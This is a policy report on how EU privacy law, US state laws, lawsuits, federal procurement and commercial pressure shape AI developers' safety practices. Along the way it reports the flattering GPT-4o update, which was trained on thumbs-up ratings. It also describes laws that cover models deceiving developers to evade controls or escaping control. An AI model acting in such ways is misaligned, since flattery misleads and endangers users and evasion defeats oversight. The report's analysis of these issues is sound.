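The Irish authority has concentrated on training data. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause a plan to train models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, better ways to object, removal of identifying details and filters on outputs. The pause kept these posts out of Meta's training data for almost a year. The authority achieved this through negotiation, without fining Meta or finding that it had broken the law.

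Days before Meta resumed, a German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest without asking for consent, partly because users could object or make their posts private and because Meta had taken steps to remove identifying details. These safeguards counted in Meta's favour, much as the EDPB's third condition would suggest. The court ruled in urgent proceedings after a preliminary examination, and a full trial could reach a different outcome.

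In August 2024 the Irish authority went straight to the Irish High Court with an urgent application over the use of EU users' public posts on X, Elon Musk's social network, to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop the disputed processing permanently, and the case ended in September. As with Meta, the authority changed what data went into a model. Neither case tested whether the model then behaved differently, and a model trained without these posts could still learn to write malware from the rest of its training data.

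### From a legal duty to an answer

Developers can meet GDPR duties at several points, most of them outside safety fine-tuning:

| Measure | Related GDPR duty | Where it acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-out from training | Right to object | Training data |
| Invented names in place of real ones | Data minimisation; legitimate interest | Training data |
| Refusal to give a private person's address | Legitimate interest; protection by design | Usually fine-tuning |
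| Suppression of a learned detail | Erasure | Further training |
| Block on a name in answers | Accuracy; erasure | Filter around the model |
| Age check at sign-up | Protection by design | Product setting |

An opt-out affects only later training runs, so a model already trained on someone's posts keeps what it learned from them until the developer retrains or replaces it.

Refusals about private individuals are the clearest case of fine-tuning, but they are hard to attribute to the GDPR. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published two weeks before the Italian ban, already described fine-tuning the model to reject requests that could violate a person's privacy rights, and gave privacy in general as the reason. OpenAI's later explanation of how it develops its models cites the GDPR as the framework for its claim of legitimate interest in using personal data for training, but does not link the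 regulation to any particular refusal.

Filters on names have mixed origins. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer" or one of several other names. OpenAI said a tool had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. The other names included a board member of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, which might point to a privacy request. They also included an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue for defamation and an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a harassment allegation. Fear of defamation suits could have produced the same filter without any European rule.

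Such filters are crude, because blocking one person's name also stops the model from discussing everyone else who has it. The Austrian privacy group noyb has challenged this approach. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave a public figure the wrong date of birth. OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also hiding other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as murdering his own children, alongside true details of his life. This time noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to fine-tune the model, which would apply the accuracy rule directly to safety training. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. OpenAI probably added web search to make the product more useful, so this improvement can't safely be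 credited to the law.

### Privacy and other kinds of safety

The GDPR improves safety where the danger comes from information about a person, for example when a stalker wants a victim's address. Age checks can also keep some children away from answers meant for adults, although a check that only asks for a date of birth is easy to get around. These protections overlap little with the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to consider.

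Critics argue that limits on data also make some safety work harder. Testers who want to know whether a recruitment assistant treats Roma applicants worse need to know which applicants are Roma, and the GDPR's Article 9 forbids the use of data on ethnicity unless an exception applies. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data, and only where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft of the Digital Omnibus extended this permission to other systems and models. Arnold & Porter's *EU Digital Omnibus* describes the draft's safeguards, which included requiring companies to show that other data would not work and to delete the sensitive data afterwards. The data-protection authorities accepted the extension in principle but wanted to limit it to cases where bias could do serious harm.

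The obstacle is smaller for tests before release. Testers can write fictional applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the model's answers, without using anyone's personal data. Finding bias in decisions about real applicants is harder because testers need to know which group each applicant belongs to.

Misuse monitoring raises a similar conflict. Someone who spreads a dangerous request over several weeks may look harmless in each conversation, so a developer has to keep logs and compare them. Those logs can contain users' medical worries or family secrets, and the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it. The law does leave room for security work. The EDPB lists improving threat detection in an information system among possible legitimate interests, and none of the Garante's 2023 conditions for ChatGPT restricted abuse monitoring.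 Cautious legal departments may still delete more than the law requires. Harm to misuse monitoring is therefore plausible, but there is little evidence of it in the enforcement record so far.

### The proposed change for AI training

Two EU bills share the name Digital Omnibus. The one that amended the AI Act became law in July 2026. The other would amend the GDPR, and EU institutions were still negotiating it that autumn.

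The most disputed provision in the Commission's proposal of November 2025 began as Article 88c. It would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest when they need personal data to develop or operate AI. In May 2026 the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, moved the provision to a recital, an introductory passage with less legal force, and in September the incoming Irish presidency restored it as Article 88 bis, according to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October, with extra safeguards for sensitive data used to develop AI systems, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports. In late October the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, and the two institutions must still agree on a final text.

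Lawyers disagree about how much the article would change. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports noyb's reading that the interests of companies that train or use AI would be presumed to prevail, even over those of people who were never their customers. Max Schrems, noyb's chairman, complains in Cybernews' *AI companies could gain wider access to Europeans' personal data* that something illegal in a spreadsheet would become legal if an AI agent did it. The European Law Blog's more restrained analysis of the 2 October text finds that the three-part test would formally survive, but that lawmakers would settle in advance part of what each developer now has to prove.

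On noyb's reading, developers would have less reason to mask names or offer generous opt-outs, since they would no longer need these safeguards to pass the balancing test. On the more restrained reading, most of that incentive would remain. The Council's text keeps the right to object in either case. Article 88 bis concerns the legal ground for using data, not its accuracy, so a developer could still breach the GDPR if its chatbot falsely said a named person had committed a crime.

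## What do US laws, courts and government buyers demand of developers?

US demands on developers come from state laws, lawsuits, federal agencies and government contracts. The state laws mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and follow them. Lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers have come closer to changing how chatbots answer. The federal government has restricted access to some models but has also demanded fewer limits on military use.

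### California's SB 53

In September 2025, California passed the first state law written specifically for frontier models, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Ten thousand chips that cross the EU threshold in 29 days would need about 290 days to cross California's. California's count includes fine-tuning as well as the main training run.

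Most of the duties fall on large developers, those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company with an equally large model must still publish basic information about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about its dangers. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

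- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form. The law therefore gives a developer little reason to train its model to refuse questions that a chemistry textbook answers.

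California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The company decides what these policies say but must then follow them. If it promises that outside biologists will test every new model and then skips the tests, California's attorney general can sue, even though SB 53 itself does not require outside testing. Because these promises are enforceable, a cautious legal department has a reason to promise less.

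The company can change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and any involvement of outsiders. A system card can serve this purpose, so a developer that already published detailed system cards might need to add very little.

SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models a company keeps for its own staff. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential.

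SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice cover many of the same subjects, with different priorities:

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25, or designation by the European Commission |
| Risks covered | Mass casualties or damage above $1 billion, by the three routes above | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation, and other large-scale risks to health, rights and society |
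| Safety framework | Public, with justified redactions | Unredacted copy to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Report on each model | Public summary of risk assessments | Detailed confidential report to the AI Office |
| Outside testing | Developer discloses how far it used outsiders | Required, with two exceptions |
| First incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
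| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI policies, found that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current state law. The theft of a model's weights would trigger a report to the EU's AI Office within five days, but California's SB 53 would count it as a critical safety incident only if it led to death or bodily injury. SB 53 also might not cover a gang's use of a model to break into several hospitals if gang members closely directed the attack, because the law covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful oversight.

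California goes further on one kind of warning sign. Even if nobody has been hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The public also learns more under California's law than under the Code, which gives more information to the EU's regulator. A journalist can read a company's framework and compare it with what the company does. Staff who manage these risks can report dangers to the attorney general, and the law forbids retaliation. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

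The fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes, although several violations could add up, and damage to its reputation could cost it more. In the text of SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that some companies' reports were inconsistent or insufficient. The law's most likely effect on the leading companies is therefore to make it harder for them to stop publishing frameworks. It could have a larger effect on companies that disclose less.

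### New York, Illinois and the question of audits

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops this ban and closely follows SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

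New York is stricter than California in some respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, disclose their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the department can add further rules without a new statute, and that New York's act lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections.

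Illinois added a requirement for outside review that California and New York had dropped. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 included annual outside audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the delay would give a young auditing industry time to grow, but the legislature then removed the requirement. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required outside evaluation, but according to CSIS, the provision met fierce opposition and was left out of the signed text.

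Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and its report must describe each departure from the law and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. The penalties match New York's.

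*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that these audits check whether a company meets its own standards. An auditor could confirm that a company kept to a lenient risk limit without judging whether the limit was safe enough. The audit would still catch a company that skipped its own tests, which outsiders can seldom detect from a system card.

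In September 2026 California added two more laws, this time regulating auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors who assess compliance with the state's AI laws to register from 2029 and bars them from reviewing their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved "independent verification organizations", which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said could judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. Neither law requires developers to hire anyone, but they have an incentive to do so because an audit can help reduce their liability for harm in court, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

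Nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. In the same order, he raised the possibility of placing verification organizations inside frontier companies and of a government-verified "kill switch". A shutdown requirement had been among the most disputed parts of SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

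None of these laws specifies which requests a frontier model must refuse. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have created a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else. That is plausible for frameworks and incident reports, since a company gains little from writing a separate safety plan for another state, such as Texas.

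A bill before the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer with a similar safety protocol meet part of the state's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety rules under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

### Lawsuits over harm to young users

American lawsuits can affect a chatbot's answers more directly than state laws on catastrophic risk can. A family can argue that a company designed a dangerous product, ask a jury for damages and demand internal documents. The company then has to defend specific choices, such as whether the model keeps talking to a teenager who describes a suicide plan.

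In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company runs Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Garcia alleged that her son had become dependent on one of these characters, and that the company had designed the product to seem human without protecting children. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company and its founders.

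Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. At that stage, she declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech and held that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design had caused her son's death.

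Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, yet no safeguard ended the conversations. OpenAI has denied causing the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its protections.

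The Raines asked the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, provide parental controls, refuse questions about suicide methods in a way users could not circumvent, and automatically end conversations about such methods. These requests are far more specific than anything in SB 53 or the EU's Code. In an amended complaint, the Raines alleged that OpenAI had weakened its instructions on self-harm before the death by telling the model to keep the conversation going instead of simply refusing. If a court accepted that argument, a developer's written rules for its model could become evidence against the developer.

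The companies made several relevant changes after the suits began:

- **October 2024:** As Garcia's suit became public, Character.AI announced new protections for minors and a pop-up message directing users who mention self-harm to a crisis line.
- **December 2024:** Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers, with stricter limits on romantic and sensitive content, days after two more families sued.
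- **September 2025:** OpenAI introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents when its systems detect signs of acute distress.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI reported that it had retrained ChatGPT's main model with the help of more than 170 clinicians. In its own test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version gave the desired response 91% of the time, up from 77%.
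- **November 2025:** Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.
- **December 2025:** OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave.
- **January 2026:** OpenAI began using signals from an account to estimate whether a ChatGPT user was under 18, and applying stricter settings if so.

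The October 2025 update changed the answers ChatGPT's model gives, while parental controls work in the product around the model. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a weakness that a single-question test would miss.

The timing strongly suggests that the suits, or the publicity around them, hastened the changes, but the companies were under other pressure too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025, the same month that bereaved parents testified in the Senate. When Character.AI announced its restrictions on minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. Italy's data-protection authority had also demanded better age checks from OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI moved to estimating users' ages only after the American suits, but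 part of the delay could be because the technology had to improve first.

State legislators soon turned some of the same protections into law. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue, which they can't do under New York's RAISE Act. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which adds independent child-safety audits for chatbot operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. California therefore regulates a product's behaviour more closely to protect children who use chatbots than to guard against weapons or cyberattacks.

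### Federal agencies and Congress

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots and how they limit harm to children. The orders did not allege that anyone had broken the law. A year later, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting a wider inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. An inquiry can lead to a case if a company has misled customers about safety, but it does not itself set a standard for how a model must behave.

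In a December 2025 order, President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. He also told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state rules that require AI models to alter truthful answers. The administration sought a national law to replace conflicting state rules but said it should leave child-safety protections in place.

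A presidential order can't repeal a state statute. Illinois passed SB 315 seven months after the order despite the administration's opposition, and New York kept its law in a weaker form. New York's governor had agreed to the amendments before the order's effects were known, so they are poor evidence that the order weakened the law.

The administration became more cautious about some models in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that it said could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. CSIS says the White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before release. A senior economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, spoke of releasing such models only once they had been "proven safe". The order that Trump signed in June made the review voluntary. Developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before a wider release.

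The government also used compulsory powers that month. On 12 June it issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, though it allowed access for specified trusted partners. The directive restricted distribution much more than anything in SB 53, but it did not require Anthropic to train the models differently.

By then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. The agreements give the government some of the access that the EU obtains by law. A company that withdrew would lose goodwill in Washington, but it would not face a fine comparable to the AI Act's.

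On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord on AI safety. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reported that Trump called it a voluntary agreement to "self-police". There is no legal penalty for ignoring the accord, whereas a company that skips its Illinois audit after 2028 could be fined. The accord may still matter to customers and investors, who can compare a company's promises with its conduct.

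Congress has not settled whether to override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state laws. That September, by contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a federal ban on developing AI that exceeds human abilities at most tasks. Neither proposal had become law by early October. CSIS suggests that the state laws could serve as a model for a federal one, since their requirements on safety frameworks, risk assessment and transparency are already similar.

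### The government as a customer

Government contracts can set conditions that a legislature might find hard to impose on every user. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means a developer should not build partisan judgments into the model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it was meant to exclude.

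Unlike SB 53, this directly restricts what a model says. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 turned it into contract terms. Agencies must obtain documents such as the developer's acceptable-use policy and a model or system card, and must give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Developers don't have to hand over model weights. If a developer fails to fix a breach within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the developer for removing the model.

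Between the order and the guidance, two developers published tests of political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions, some neutral and some emotionally charged, on 100 topics. It checked the answers for faults including expressing a political opinion as the model's own, presenting only one side and refusing without good reason. By its own scoring, OpenAI's GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors.

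Anthropic's test, published in November, used 1,350 pairs of requests. One request in a pair might ask for an essay supporting a Republican health policy and the other for one supporting a Democratic health policy. A model did well if it treated both with equal care. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89%. Anthropic used one of its own models as the main grader, so small differences between companies deserve little weight.

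The order may have encouraged both companies to publish, but it probably did not create their interest in neutrality. By February 2025, five months before the order, OpenAI had already instructed its models to take an objective point of view. Meta had advertised reduced political bias in its Llama 4 models that April. Both companies also sell to people across the political spectrum, who would have complained about bias even if there were no federal contracts.

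The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how much a supplier may restrict the government's use of its model. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to seek AI contracts that permit any lawful use. Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that the law, not a contractor, should set the limits on military operations.

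Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some of them up to six months to do so. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted lawful use as the general standard but said the contract contained protections against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

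Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different statute. Neither ruling settled how far the government can penalise a supplier that insists on restrictions.

The Pentagon was asking for less restraint from the same company whose models the government would place under export controls in June. These demands can be consistent if officials want to use a powerful model freely themselves while keeping it from others. But they give a developer different incentives for different safeguards. Strong security around the weights helps the developer win government work, but it can lose the contract if it firmly refuses to support certain military uses.

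State safety laws offer limited help in such a conflict. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. If California required a developer to publish information that a Pentagon contract kept secret, the contract would prevail. The exception doesn't cover commercial customers, so California could still require the company to report publicly on a model that it supplies to the military on confidential terms.

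## What do customers, investors and rivals reward?

Customers reward safety when a failure is easy to see and harms them. They reward it less when a safeguard makes a product slower, colder or less helpful, and a developer that waits for test results can lose business to one that doesn't. These pressures have visibly changed how ChatGPT responds to its users and what developers promise about pausing. It is much harder to show that businesses pay more for a safer model.

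### How commerce can raise safety

A bank that uses a model to answer customers can lose money if the model invents a fee or reveals someone's balance, so it has a reason to test models before buying one. Sellers appeal to this concern. Mistral, which lets businesses download its models' weights, told Axios that customers can build in the safety controls they need in their own context (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral was defending itself against a failing safety grade, and its statement doesn't show that customers pay for these controls.

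Large contracts are also ambiguous evidence. Anthropic (2026) announced that the accounting and consulting firm KPMG had agreed to make Claude available to more than 276,000 employees. KPMG may have valued Anthropic's reputation for safety, but it may equally have cared about price or the quality of the model's work. To separate these motives, a researcher would need to compare prices or contract renewals for models that differ mainly in safety, or track a developer's revenue after a safety incident.

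Insurance could reward safety more directly if insurers charged developers less for better safeguards. But insurers would have to predict losses, and pre-release tests are of limited help with that.

Developers also have reason to worry about one another's failures, since a scandal at one company can bring distrust and new laws for all. In September 2026, after several hacking incidents involving AI agents, leading developers called for industry-led safety standards. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted industry practices to develop alongside government oversight, partly to avoid a competitive "race to the bottom". Shared standards would make it harder for a careless company to undercut a careful one, and would also give developers more influence over the rules.

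### The flattering ChatGPT update

Customers first rewarded a fault in a ChatGPT update, then forced OpenAI to withdraw the update in April 2025. The update made GPT-4o, the default model, excessively flattering. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

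Fine-tuning was part of the cause. OpenAI uses several scores, called reward signals, to rate a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and it had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. If users give a thumbs-up to praise for a weak business plan and a thumbs-down to honest criticism, training on those ratings makes praise more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

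Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version while others kept the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said users in the test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery, although Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI chose to launch and later called the decision wrong.

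The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and users immediately began to complain. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and started restoring an earlier version on Monday. It then promised to test for flattery before releases and to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user data looked good. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not take effect until three months later, so they could not have compelled the withdrawal.

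Reputational pressure worked quickly in this case because many users could see the fault and disliked it. It worked less well on the version that OpenAI restored. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and the restored version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because reverting to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

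### Engagement after the withdrawal

ChatGPT's safety record over the following months shows why return visits are a poor measure of whether a chatbot is good for people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases do not establish how often ChatGPT caused the crisis. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had earlier surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people already struggling may have used the chatbot more. In either case, a company that maximises use will attract more of the people at risk.

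In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. Some customers found the safer model cold and said they felt they had lost a friend.

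In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told OpenAI staff the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who could see the message. A linked memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could relax its restrictions. Customers could soon choose a friendlier personality.

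These choices show that a safety improvement created a commercial problem that managers felt they had to solve. They do not prove that ChatGPT became dangerous again, because a chatbot can have a warmer tone and still handle crises better than before. Investors added to the commercial pressure. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion and needed billions more for chips, data centres and staff, which made growth in paying users important. The wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT gave the company a reason for caution, because they made the same design choices a legal risk.

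### Speed and complaints about refusals

Fast releases leave less time for tests. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of whether its models could help people with dangerous biology, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results arrive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's own disclosure, that outside testing of a flagship model finished only after the company's staff had been using it widely for some time. Customers were not yet exposed, but a model able to attack the company's systems from inside could have done so before the testing finished.

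Complaints about refusals create a different pressure. A hospital toxicologist whose questions a model keeps blocking may switch to a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect in May 2025, addressed this concern by requiring the company to choose, among temporary safeguards that met its safety criteria, those that changed customers' experience least. Anthropic also exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content. An exemption can help a legitimate researcher without helping an attacker if the vetting is good, but one granted to please a customer after poor vetting leaves a gap in the safeguard.

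### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. Its policy, first published in September 2023, matched capability thresholds to safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was designed mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons.

The May 2025 version, 2.2, set out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready:

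1. Anthropic would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or storing the weights on an isolated network.
2. If it could not do so, it would withdraw the model from customers or, where security was the problem, delete the weights.
3. It would not train another model of equal or greater capability without ASL-3 security. If a model reached that capability during training, Anthropic would pause until the security was in place.

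*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, points to a footnote about competitors that made an exception to the promise. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version, of October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to press the US government to act on the risk.

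Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological risks. More demanding measures, such as security against theft by the most capable states, are now recommendations.

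Anthropic kept some conditional commitments to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or greatly accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
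| Every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is level or ahead | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row describes the situation that worries Anthropic. The company argues that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

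Besides competition, Anthropic cited the limits of its tests, which often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. This weakened the case for asking others to act. It also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. By contrast, it had introduced ASL-3 in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. Anthropic thus kept the safeguards it could manage alone and made the more demanding ones depend on others.

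The argument is reasonable if a pause would let a less careful company take the lead and safety research requires access to the most advanced models. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and the company deciding whether to continue also earns money by continuing. A pause could also have influenced governments. Williams and Freund argue that it would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, whereas a report admitting high risk while justifying a release would attract less attention.

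Their overall judgement is still fairly favourable. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy could also discourage candour, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold might trigger an expensive delay. In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' overall risk. Anthropic sets the goals and grades its own progress, and outside review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

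The change weakened a promise about the future without lowering any safeguard then in use. Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Later versions did not restore the pledge as a general rule. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which is not a commitment outsiders can hold it to. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which still included an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

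### Looser pledges elsewhere

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks.

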